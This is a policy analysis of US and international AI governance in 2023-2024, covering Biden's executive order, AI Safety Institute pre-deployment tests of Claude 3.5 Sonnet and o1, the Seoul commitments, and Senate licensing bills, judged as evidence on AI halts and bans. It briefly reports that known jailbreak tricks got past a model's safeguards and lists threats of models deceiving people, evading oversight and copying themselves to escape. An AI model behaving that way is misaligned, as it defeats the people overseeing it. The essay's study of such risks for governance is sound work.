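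xAI released Grok-3 about four weeks after the revocation, so it must have done much of the training, and certainly the planning, while the order was in force. Planned training was reportable, but nobody outside the company and the government can tell whether xAI reported it. ESM3 crossed the biological threshold well before the revocation, and the public record doesn't show what its developers told the department either.

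### The AI Safety Institute

In London, two days after Biden signed the order, Vice President Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute (AISI). It sat within NIST and was to develop tests and guidelines for advanced AI.

On 29 August 2024, AISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company would give it access to major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, and AISI would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the agreements as not legally binding. The government could therefore require companies to report on their own tests, but its experts got access to the models themselves through a voluntary arrangement. The administration might have tried to demand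 access under section 705, which allows inspections of premises and property, but section 4.2 required only information.

AISI and the British institute published results from two joint tests in 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers a model released on 22 October, and its *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers one released on 5 December. In both cases the institutes gave the company their findings before the release and published a summary afterwards.

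They asked the models questions with known answers, had experts probe them, and tested them as agents, giving them software tools to attempt tasks with many steps. They compared each model with earlier ones. The table gives the main scores, with the best score by any comparison model in brackets. "AI development" measures how much a model improved other AI models, where 100 percent is the most humans had achieved.

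| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges (US) | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks (UK) | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| AI development (US) | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

These figures compare each model with its predecessors, and the differences were mostly small. They do not measure whether a model was dangerous, and AISI had set no score that would count as a warning. In biology, AISI also compared the new Claude model with human experts, and the model did significantly worse on most sets of multiple-choice questions. With specialist biology software, it sometimes did better than the experts. That result might have been relevant to a tripwire, but answering research questions is quite different from guiding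 a novice through making a weapon.

The institutes also tested the Claude model's safeguards, and in most cases publicly known tricks got past those in the version AISI examined. Karnofsky's scheme would have required safeguards that reliably stop a determined user, at least if the model had the dangerous capability. The agreement left Anthropic free to release the model, and it did. NIST cautioned that developers may have other protections and that these results alone could not determine the model's risks.

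The version of o1 that the institutes tested had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, so they had to build workarounds. NIST acknowledged that a better-adapted version might score higher on many of the tests. If a halt had depended on these scores, a formatting fault could have hidden a capability that should have triggered it. The institutes called both sets of findings preliminary and noted that their time and resources were limited.

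### Objections to the order

Critics accused Biden of stretching the Defense Production Act. In a January 2025 paper for the Mercatus Center, a research centre that usually favours light regulation, Ashley Mehra pointed out that the Act exists for national defence, while the order also addressed discrimination and lost jobs. If a president can demand reports from any industry that might one day matter to the military, the Act covers nearly the whole economy.

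The text of section 705 of the Defense Production Act is a better defence of the order's reporting requirements than the argument that presidents use the Act often. Section 705 expressly covers industry studies and lets the president judge what information is necessary. Roll Call pointed out that Trump had used the Act during the COVID-19 pandemic to control exports of medical goods and increase the production of supplies, but buying and directing medical supplies in an emergency is a different exercise of power from demanding safety tests from software companies.

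The mismatch Mehra describes is also weaker for section 4.2 than for the order as a whole, because the reports concerned weapons, cyberattacks and model security, not discrimination or jobs. Still, an open-ended duty to report every quarter goes well beyond a study, and no court ruled on that duty before the order was revoked.

*Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), submitted for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, also challenged the use of compute thresholds. The general case against these thresholds is strong. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training compute, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. A developer can also improve a model's results by letting it compute for longer when it answers a question, as OpenAI did with o1, and training compute doesn't include this extra computation.

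Epoch AI warned in *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* that a model could escape the lower biological threshold if a significant share of its training data, but less than half, was biological. For example, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, 40 percent of them on biological sequences, would use 4 × 10²⁴ operations on biological data, which is 40 times the biological threshold. But because its data is not mainly biological, the general threshold would apply, and the model's total is only a tenth of that threshold.

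*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) reports that supporters of compute thresholds by then included scholars, AI laboratories and several governments. Supporters can argue that a developer at least knows how much compute it will use before training starts, without claiming that compute measures danger. The order also required the Commerce Department to keep the reporting conditions up to date.

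Despite this flaw, compute may be good enough for deciding which developers must report, though a poor basis for deciding which must stop. A developer whose harmless model crosses a reporting threshold only has to fill in some forms, but would lose the model if the same threshold triggered a halt.

Federal law required the Commerce Department to consider how its proposed rule would affect small firms, and the department concluded that the effect would not be significant. It treated a business as small if it had at most $47 million in annual revenue and 1,500 employees, and it expected every company above the reporting thresholds to be far richer. It estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or about eight weeks of one employee's time.

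The department's assurances about small firms are convincing for general models in 2024. They might have become less so as computing grew cheaper, though the department noted that updates to the thresholds could limit the number of companies affected. The concern about small firms is stronger for biology models, which reach their reporting threshold with a thousandth of the compute. A young company built one such model, ESM3. The assurances did not cover these models because the proposal left them for a separate survey.

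### What the order implies for halts and bans

The order is the best evidence so far that the Biden administration was willing to impose requirements on frontier developers. It named dangers that would suit a tripwire, and it required companies to report their findings to the government. Requiring them to act on a bad result would have been a fairly natural next step.

The administration did not take that step, but its weak legal position explains this about as well as reluctance does. The August 2024 agreements are stronger evidence of reluctance because, like the promises of July 2023, they needed no statute. AISI could have asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back a new model until it had finished testing, or until they had fixed a serious problem. The terms NIST announced cover access, research and feedback, but include no right to delay a release. Biden in a second term, or Harris as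 president, would probably have accepted a tripwire halt if Congress had passed one, but there is little sign that either would have fought for it.

The order is more clearly at odds with a ban. It treated American leadership in AI as a goal and set a general reporting threshold that few if any existing models had reached, assuming that companies would soon pass it and should report when they did. Section 4.2 does not mention superintelligence, and it addresses models that evade human control by requiring companies to report. That requirement makes sense for someone who expects to manage the danger as it appears, but much less sense for someone who thinks nobody should build such a system.

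The reports would have been useful to a government with either policy. To enforce a ban, officials would need to know where the large clusters are and who plans to train on them, and section 4.2 required companies to report both.

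## 2024: risk thresholds abroad and limits on the government's own AI

On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to set limits on the risks their models could pose, and not to develop or deploy a model that they could not keep within those limits. The White House had not obtained this promise in July 2023. The next day, ministers from 27 countries, including the United States, and a representative of the European Union agreed to work on risk thresholds too. This is the closest the Biden administration came to a tripwire halt in an international text, but no government promised to make companies stop.

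### What the companies promised

Britain and South Korea hosted the summit and announced the companies' promise. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists 16 signatories, including all seven companies from the White House announcement of July 2023. Nine were American. The others included Zhipu, a Chinese developer, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates.

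AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, in which each company agreed to assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Each company also agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to monitor how close its models came to them. It would continue to develop and deploy a model that reached a threshold only if it judged that safeguards would keep the remaining risk below that threshold. It committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could do this.

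The companies' commitment is, in outline, a tripwire halt, with a condition, someone to measure it, a duty to stop and terms for resuming. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the pause letter of March 2023, read it that way. In the UK government's announcement, he welcomed the companies' commitment to halt models that present extreme risks until they can make them safe, and said that other regulation would obviously have to accompany it.

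Each company chooses its own thresholds, with advice from its home government only "as appropriate". It also runs the tests, or chooses who does, and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Two companies could therefore find the same capability in their models and reach opposite conclusions without either violating its commitments. The text requires that it be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, which should rule out the vaguest thresholds, but a company could still set a clear one so high that no model would reach it for years. The companies also reserved the right to change their approach if they published their reasons.

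METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, compared company safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that some included conditions for halting both development and deployment when safeguards are insufficient. These policies remained voluntary, and METR noted that developers may update them as their understanding of the risks improves.

### What the governments promised

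Leaders of the European Union and ten countries, including the United States, issued the Seoul Declaration on 21 May. It "notes" the companies' commitments but does not mention thresholds. The ministers' statement of 22 May is more specific. Both texts are in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

In their statement, the ministers from 27 countries acknowledged that governments have a role in identifying the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without appropriate safeguards. They said severe risks could come from a model that meaningfully helped non-state actors to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. Another possible source was a model's ability to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting around its safeguards, or copying and adapting itself without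 permission. Biden's executive order had used similar dangers to define the models that developers had to report.

The UK government's announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, described this as an agreement to develop "shared risk thresholds". The ministers' own statement was more cautious. They planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They did not promise to adopt any proposal, and they did not specify what a government should do when a model crosses a threshold.

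| | Companies, 21 May 2024 | Ministers, 22 May 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Thresholds that each company sets | Thresholds still to be identified |
| Who measures | The company, with outside evaluators as appropriate | Not settled, though ministers saw a growing role for governments in promoting outside evaluations |
| Duty to stop | Yes, if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold | None |
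| Enforcement | None beyond publicity and the company's internal governance | None |

China had signed a vaguer declaration at Bletchley. In Seoul, it attended the ministerial meetings but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). The Chinese government had therefore not agreed to help define a dangerous model, although Zhipu had promised to hold one back.

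By the summer of 2024, most of the parts of a US rule for halting dangerous AI development existed separately: the reports required by the executive order, the companies' promise in Seoul to stop, and the ministers' list of dangerous capabilities. But if a company reported a dangerous result and kept training, the Commerce Department could not have enforced the Seoul promise. The Paris summit did not produce agreed thresholds, and the United States, under President Trump, refused to sign its final statement.

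### A treaty that let states choose how to treat companies

Unlike the Seoul texts, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence binds the states that ratify it. It comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union. The United States is not a member, but it took part in the negotiations as an observer and signed on 5 September 2024, the day the convention opened for signature. The convention requires each party to adopt or maintain measures to keep activities involving AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024).

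Article 16 contains the convention's only mention of a ban. It requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. If a government concluded that police were using facial recognition in a way that violated human rights, it would have to consider banning that use but could choose a milder measure.

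The article covers uses of AI, so it is poorly suited to either a tripwire halt or a superintelligence ban. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen is dangerous because of what it can do, even if nobody has yet used it that way. The Council of Europe convention also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so most frontier training runs would presumably fall outside it. The convention excludes national defence entirely, and states need not apply it to AI activities that protect their national security.

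The sharpest dispute was over whether the convention should cover private companies. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, used interviews to reconstruct the negotiations, which the European Commission and the United States dominated. American officials said from the start that they could accept binding rules only for public bodies and for companies working on their behalf. They wanted the convention to leave out other companies unless a state opted to include them. The Commission wanted it to cover those companies unless a state opted to exempt them.

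Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* reported that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain had threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to private companies. The United States largely got what it wanted. Article 3 requires each state to address the risks that private companies create, but the state can do so either by applying the convention's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". The Commission secured a requirement that each state declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, though a state can change its declaration at any time.

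Hoxtell explains the American position mainly by domestic law. Congress was still debating whether to regulate AI, and the administration could not commit companies to duties it had no power to impose. This explains why it refused a treaty that would have covered companies without an opt-out. It doesn't explain why the administration also rejected the version with an opt-out, which it could have signed while exempting American companies. Hoxtell notes that the final text spared Washington the political inconvenience of openly exempting companies from a human rights treaty. Avoiding that inconvenience seems to explain the second rejection better than a lack of legal power does.

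According to Hoxtell, company representatives said little because they realised early that the treaty would be largely uncontentious for them, and American firms did not expect it to lead directly to new rules for them. Campaigners were much less satisfied. The group AlgorithmWatch warned that leaving out the private sector would send "a dangerous signal", and Javadi, in *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us*, called the result a get-out clause. Defenders of the compromise argued that a modest treaty with many members may achieve more than a strict one that the main AI powers refuse to join. Several European governments accepted this argument, partly because the European Union's own AI law already covered their companies.

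On national security, though, the United States wanted a stricter treaty than the Europeans did. Its officials argued that the convention should cover national security uses of AI, so that governments that disregard human rights, such as China's, would have to accept limits on those uses to join. The European Commission had no mandate from its member states to agree, and the Americans eventually gave way. This account rests on a few interviews, but it suggests that the administration was willing to accept binding limits on some of the government's most sensitive activities.

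The compromise secured an American signature, but as of October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows neither a US ratification nor a US declaration on private companies. Of the 21 signatories, only the European Union has ratified, in May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The European Union is not a member state, so four more signatories must ratify, including at least three member states. If the United States ratified, Article 35 would allow it to withdraw by giving notice, effective after a little over three months.

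### The rule for federal agencies

The government was more willing to set binding limits on its own use of AI. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies and their spending, issued a memorandum on how agencies could use AI. It set extra requirements for systems that affected people's rights or safety, such as software that controls part of a power grid or helps decide who gets a benefit. Agencies had to assess the likely effects of each system, test it in realistic conditions, monitor it and train the staff who used it. They had to stop using any system that did not meet the requirements by 1 December 2024.

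Vice President Harris gave the example of a veterans' hospital that wanted to use AI to help doctors diagnose patients. The Department of Veterans Affairs would first have to show that the system did not produce racially biased diagnoses. Harris had stressed this kind of present harm in London the previous November. A stop order was a sensible remedy because the hospital could go back to diagnosing patients without the software.

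The memorandum had the same basic parts as a tripwire. Non-compliance was the trigger, the agency measured it, and the agency could resume using a system once it had met the requirements. But the trigger depended on whether the agency managed risk properly, not on how capable the model was. An agency could comply while using the most powerful model on the market, and the model's supplier could continue to train a successor.

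Agencies could ask for extra time to meet the memorandum's requirements, and an agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical work. The memorandum did not cover the intelligence agencies or AI used in national security systems. OMB oversaw compliance, but citizens generally could not sue an agency just for ignoring the memorandum.

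In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced this memorandum with one that put more emphasis on speeding up the government's use of AI. It merged the rights and safety categories into one, "high-impact AI", and gave agencies another year to comply. It still required testing before deployment, impact assessments and human oversight, and agencies still had to stop using high-impact systems that did not meet the minimum requirements, unless they obtained a waiver. These limits on agencies remained even though Trump had revoked the reporting requirement for companies in January 2025.

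The duty to stop using a system survived partly because Congress had already told OMB, in the AI in Government Act of 2020, to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI. The duty also suited the new administration, which wanted agencies to adopt AI faster, because officials are more likely to buy systems that they trust. Its survival shows that an administration hostile to AI regulation could accept such a rule, at least when it applied only to the government. It therefore does not suggest that the administration would have accepted a halt for developers.

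### The national security memorandum

Biden dealt with the military and the intelligence agencies separately. His National Security Memorandum on AI, of 24 October 2024, came with a framework that divided their uses of AI into prohibited uses and "high-impact" uses, which required extra safeguards. Among other things, agencies could not use AI to:

- track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights
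- infer a person's religion, ethnicity or political identity from biometric data alone
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status
- remove human control from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons

These prohibitions resemble a superintelligence ban more than a tripwire in that they applied from the start and did not depend on a test result. Some added little because they forbade agencies to use AI for things that were already unlawful, such as suppressing free speech. Others were conditional. For example, an agency could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only if it had tested the system rigorously and used trained people to oversee the estimates. None of the prohibitions limited how capable a model could be or what a company could build.

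The memorandum's goals for development were more ambitious. It made American leadership in AI a national security goal and directed agencies to help protect developers from spies and to speed up construction of data centres and power supplies. It also directed AISI to try, within 180 days, to test at least two frontier models before their release, if the companies cooperated.

If AISI or another agency found that a model could significantly harm public safety, AISI was also instructed to pass the finding to the developer, along with any recommendations for reducing the risk. By October 2024 the administration had considered what should happen after a dangerous finding, and it chose to advise the company, which could then decide for itself whether to stop.

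### Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024 Biden met President Xi Jinping of China in Lima, Peru. According to the White House account, the two leaders affirmed that humans must maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully and develop it prudently.

The United States had already adopted this position in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and the October 2024 framework repeated it as an order to federal agencies. China's agreement was new. In May 2024, an American arms control official had publicly urged China and Russia to make such a commitment, the same month American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in Geneva.

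The statement is a political declaration, with no inspections, definitions or penalties. It leaves unclear, for instance, how much an AI system may contribute to a warning of incoming missiles before a human decision becomes a formality. Still, the United States and China accepted the same absolute limit on AI at a time when American officials often cited China as a reason not to slow down. The two countries agreed to a broader dialogue on AI in September 2026.

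This limit was unusually easy to agree on. Neither president had much to gain from letting a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and neither had to give up a model, a data centre or a commercial product. A side that broke the commitment would mainly endanger itself. A country that secretly broke a superintelligence ban, however, might hope to gain a decisive advantage, so each side would want to inspect the other's data centres. The Lima statement did not provide for such inspections.

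### Two readings of 2024

On a hopeful reading, these measures were early steps towards a conditional halt. Governments could hardly order companies to stop at a threshold that nobody had defined, so it made sense to name the dangers, build up institutes to test for them and ask companies to write down their own limits. Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, took this view of the Seoul commitments, saying they helped to lay the foundation for domestic regulation. The pace was not unreasonable either, since even Karnofsky was not yet asking for binding tripwires.

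On a more sceptical reading, Washington accepted only limits that put no burden on American developers. It bound its own agencies, kept the convention from applying automatically to companies, and agreed with China on something both countries already had good reason to do. The limits that did apply to companies, such as those agreed at Seoul, were voluntary.

The sceptical reading describes the international record better, but it is too strong for the whole period. The 2023 reporting rules placed a small burden on developers. Under the OMB memorandum, a company could also lose a federal customer if its product failed an agency's tests. The administration had much clearer authority over its agencies than over private training runs, so some of the difference in how it treated them reflects what the law allowed.

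Two decisions are harder to explain by a lack of authority. One is the refusal of an opt-out in the Council of Europe talks. This is only indirect evidence about halts, because the convention was mainly about human rights and would not have stopped a training run. The other is AISI's August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, whose published terms gave it no say over releases, even though both companies had made the Seoul promise three months earlier. Access to the models was valuable and voluntary, and officials may have worried about losing it if they asked for tougher terms. If so, they put learning about dangerous models ahead of having a say in their release.

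### What 2024 implies for halts and bans

In 2024, the Biden administration moved closer in principle to supporting tripwire halts. It publicly accepted that some capabilities could create severe risks, that governments should help define the thresholds, and that its experts should test for them. Those views would have made it hard to argue that a company should be free to release a model that had crossed an agreed threshold without adequate safeguards. The administration would probably have accepted a halt that Congress enacted, and backed one that the main developers had already agreed to among themselves, but it showed much less willingness to impose one over their objections.

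The evidence suggests that the administration would not have supported a ban on superintelligence, although it prohibited certain uses of AI completely and sought the same commitment from China in the nuclear case. The October memorandum combined limits on use, such as forbidding a general to delegate a nuclear launch to AI, with the aim of having American companies build the most capable model in the world. A superintelligence ban would have required the administration to abandon that aim.

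## Proposals of 2023 and 2024 to license or block advanced models

Only Congress could have created a power to stop dangerous models that a new president could not revoke alone. Biden's executive order required companies to report to the government, and the promises made at Seoul were not legally binding. In 2023 and 2024, several senators from both parties and a small consultancy hired by the State Department proposed going further, but none of their proposals became law.

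| Proposal | Who decides | Grounds for a block | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sam Altman's testimony, May 2023 | A new licensing agency | A powerful model fails safety tests | Loss of the licence |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September 2023 | An independent oversight body | The developer lacks required testing, risk management or reporting | Not specified, beyond enforcement by the body and lawsuits |
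| Gladstone AI report, March 2024 | A new federal agency | Training above a compute cap | Illegal to exceed the cap; possible jail for publishing model weights |
| Romney group's framework, April 2024 | An agency or coordinating body, still to be chosen | Weak safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear threats | Not specified |
| Romney group's bill, December 2024 | A new office in the Commerce Department | The same threats, plus radiological ones | Up to ten years in prison; up to $1 million a day |

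### Licensing plans in 2023

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 May 2023, two months before his company made its voluntary commitments to the White House. He proposed a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Before release, a model would have to pass specific tests, such as showing that it could not copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Independent experts would audit the results.

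Senator Jon Ossoff asked Sam Altman which models the law should cover. Altman thought a compute threshold would be easiest, though the government would have to adjust it as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. A capability threshold would be more accurate, but an agency that relied on it alone would struggle to license training, because capabilities often become clear only afterward.

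Senator Lindsey Graham, a Republican, compared the idea to licensing nuclear power plants. He wanted an agency that could put a company out of business by withdrawing its licence, and Altman agreed that it should have that power. The law firm Pillsbury listed Graham and three Democrats, Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker, among the senators who supported a federal AI agency at the hearing. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, told reporters that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs", according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*.

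Altman's proposal was narrower than this enthusiasm suggests. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licensing scheme was meant for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks, and not for what existing models could do. He said that reaching AGI might take a long time. A company can support strict rules on those terms without expecting them to affect its next product.

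Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, wanted wider coverage. Their September 2023 framework, published by Blumenthal's office, would have required companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. It gave GPT-4 as an example of a general-purpose model, so it would have covered a model already on sale. To get a licence, a developer would have needed programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting harmful incidents.

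These conditions concern how a company operates. A developer could have all four programmes and still find that its model helped novices make a pathogen, and the framework did not specify that the body should then refuse a licence. The body probably could have refused one, since a company that ignored such a finding would not be managing its risks properly. Still, the framework is better evidence that Blumenthal and Hawley wanted binding regulation than that they wanted such findings to trigger an automatic halt.

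Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that a licensing law would first have to define its key elements. The two senators did not turn the licensing plan into a bill before that Congress ended, although in 2025 they introduced a different bill to block deployment.

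### The Gladstone report

The strongest proposed limit came from outside government. In *Defense in Depth*, Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) proposed a legal cap on the size of training runs. They wrote it for Gladstone AI, a four-person firm that interviewed more than 200 people for the project, according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*. The State Department commissioned the work in November 2022 under a contract that TIME put at $250,000.

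Under the plan, Congress would make it illegal to train a model with more than a certain amount of compute, which a new agency would set. One example in the report, according to a TIME article quoted by OODA Loop, was a cap just above the compute used for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Developers would also need permission to train and deploy models above a second, lower threshold. TIME also said the report urged the authorities to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with jail for violators.

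The example cap was very low. Outside estimates put GPT-4 well below the reporting threshold in Biden's order, so a cap just above the leading models would probably have banned some training runs that developers did not have to report. In a reply included in *On the Gladstone Report*, a LessWrong post, the report's team stressed that its compute figures were only illustrations.

A cap like this is closer to a superintelligence ban than to a tripwire halt, because it applies before anyone has found a danger, and a developer cannot lift it by adding safeguards. It would be an imperfect ban, because more efficient training could produce more capable models below the cap, and the agency might raise it.

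Harris and colleagues tried to deal with foreign competition by putting the steps of their plan in a particular order. According to Claims Journal's *AI is Creating New Categories of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024), the government would begin with interim safeguards, including export controls on the AI supply chain. It would use the time gained to build up oversight, then create the regulatory agency, and finally extend the regime to other countries. Harris and colleagues assessed the trade-offs by estimating how long an actor starting from scratch would need to train a system equal to the best in the world. The plan thus depended on export controls delaying rivals for long enough, which was uncertain.

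The report's first page carries a disclaimer that its views do not reflect those of the State Department or the US government, and an official repeated this to CNN in a story carried by KRDO. Robyn Patterson, a White House spokesperson, responded that Biden's executive order was the "most significant action any government in the world has taken" on AI, as quoted in The Business Standard's *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans*. Her answer defended existing policy and did not address the cap. The State Department's payment shows that somebody there wanted a study of AI risks in 2022, but it is weak evidence about whether the administration would have accepted the study's recommendations.

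### From the Romney framework to a bill

A month later, on 16 April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney (Republican), Jerry Moran (Republican), Jack Reed (Democrat) and Angus King (independent) sent a narrower framework to the Senate's AI working group. According to the letter, published by the Office of Senator Jack Reed (2024), it would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order. The office's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* described these models as "still yet to be developed".

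A developer would notify the oversight body before starting a training run, build in safeguards and protect the model from theft. It would then need a licence to release the model. Licences could be tiered, so that anyone might download a low-risk model but only vetted customers could use a riskier one. The senators did not choose who would run the system. Their options were the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, or a coordinating body like the committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks.

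On 19 December 2024 the four senators and Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. The bill proposed a new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, headed by an official confirmed by the Senate. Within a year of enactment the office would design an evaluation and set a baseline, a measure of how well a person could create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat without a frontier model. Karnofsky's ideal experiment uses the same comparison.

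The developer would run the evaluation itself and send the results to the office with its notice that it wanted to deploy. The office could then open a review lasting up to 90 days, ask for more material and score the results against a standard rubric. If it found risks to national security that were not sufficiently mitigated, it could prohibit deployment but would have to explain why. The developer could ask for another review, also limited to 90 days, or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

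Of the proposals, this came closest to a binding tripwire halt. It had a trigger, a public body to judge the evidence, an enforceable duty and a way to lift the block. As a statute, it would have remained in force after a change of president. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could have faced up to ten years in prison. Companies that broke other requirements could have been fined up to $1 million a day, far more than the $10,000 maximum under the Defense Production Act.

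The bill restricted deployment, which it defined as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody, but it gave the review office no power to stop training. A company whose model failed the review could have kept it, used it internally and trained a larger one. The bill also dropped the April framework's requirement that developers notify the government before training. Developers would have had to follow security and red-teaming standards during training, and the Attorney General could have gone to court to enforce them. A judge might conceivably have halted a badly secured training run on that basis.

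The bill also replaced the licence proposed in the April framework with a power to object. The framework would have required a developer to get approval before releasing a model. The bill would have required the developer to test the model and notify the office, but did not expressly require it to wait for the review to finish. The Commerce Secretary could have closed this gap through regulations on timing. Otherwise, a developer might have published the model's weights during the 90-day review, and a later prohibition could not have recovered every copy.

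The office could not require evaluations for anything beyond the five listed threats. Biden's order had included models that evade human control, but the bill did not let the office block a model for that reason. MIRI had already praised the April framework in its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), while asking the senators to add this danger, since a system nobody can control could cause a catastrophe even when its users mean well. The senators kept the bill limited to misuse, which made it easier to defend to colleagues worried about terrorists but much less useful for restraining superintelligence.

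### Other priorities in Washington

The working group that received the April framework consisted of Chuck Schumer, Martin Heinrich, Todd Young and Mike Rounds, who had objected to the pause proposal in 2023. In their May 2024 roadmap for AI policy, they called for at least $32 billion a year of federal spending on AI outside defence and asked Senate committees to work out when the law should require testing before deployment. They did not propose a licence or a power to block a model. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) reported that the roadmap and its associated material mentioned existential risks only once, in a remark that some participants in one briefing were "quite concerned" about severe harm while others were more optimistic.

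In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI, which it defined as AI that would match or exceed humans in every cognitive domain. Such a system would also count as superintelligence, so the commission was recommending public funding for technology that a superintelligence ban would prohibit. It also recommended giving AI projects top priority with suppliers, using a system based on the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting rules.

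The commission's recommendations were not binding, and Congress did not create the programme that year. But by late 2024 an official advisory body was treating the race to AGI as a national goal, while no comparable body was recommending a limit on AI capabilities.

### Why the proposals failed

The simplest explanation for the December bill's failure is that the senators introduced it 15 days before that Congress ended, and Romney was retiring. AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024) lists its introduction as the only action, and AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) records it as defunct. Romney called it a starting point for Congress and the incoming administration, according to the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. The Senate never voted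 on the bill, so its failure is weak evidence of how much support it had.

The earlier proposals had more time but no obvious route through the Senate. Blumenthal and Hawley worked from the Judiciary Committee, while the December bill went to the Commerce Committee. Two of the Romney group's other options would have involved the committees that oversee energy and foreign investment. The working group could have chosen one plan and pressed the committees to take it up, but its roadmap left legislation to the committees' normal procedures.

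The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* was a much milder bill, whose Title I dealt with voluntary standards and testing. The Commerce Committee approved it on 31 July 2024, according to LegiScan's record of the bill (2024), but it never became law either. Congress's failure to pass a blocking power is therefore only weak evidence that it opposed blocking powers in particular.

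Companies disagreed about licensing from the start. At the May 2023 hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM argued for regulating particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself, and she did not think a new agency was necessary. When Graham pressed her, she conceded that some AI tools might need a licence. IBM later urged lawmakers to avoid licensing, Roll Call reported. By May 2025 Altman had also changed his emphasis, telling senators that the country needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", according to Fortune (2025). Licensing thus lost its best-known supporter in the industry, though only after the proposals had failed in 2024.

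Concern about China influenced both supporters and opponents of the proposals. Graham told Altman in 2023 that no scheme would quite work unless it dealt with China. The Romney group wanted American developers to keep their advantage over foreign adversaries, and put "American dominance" in the title of its bill. Competition with China is a strong objection to a unilateral cap on training, because rivals could use the cap to catch up. It is a weaker objection to a block on release, because the developer keeps the model and can continue its research, although it may lose the revenue that funds the next model.

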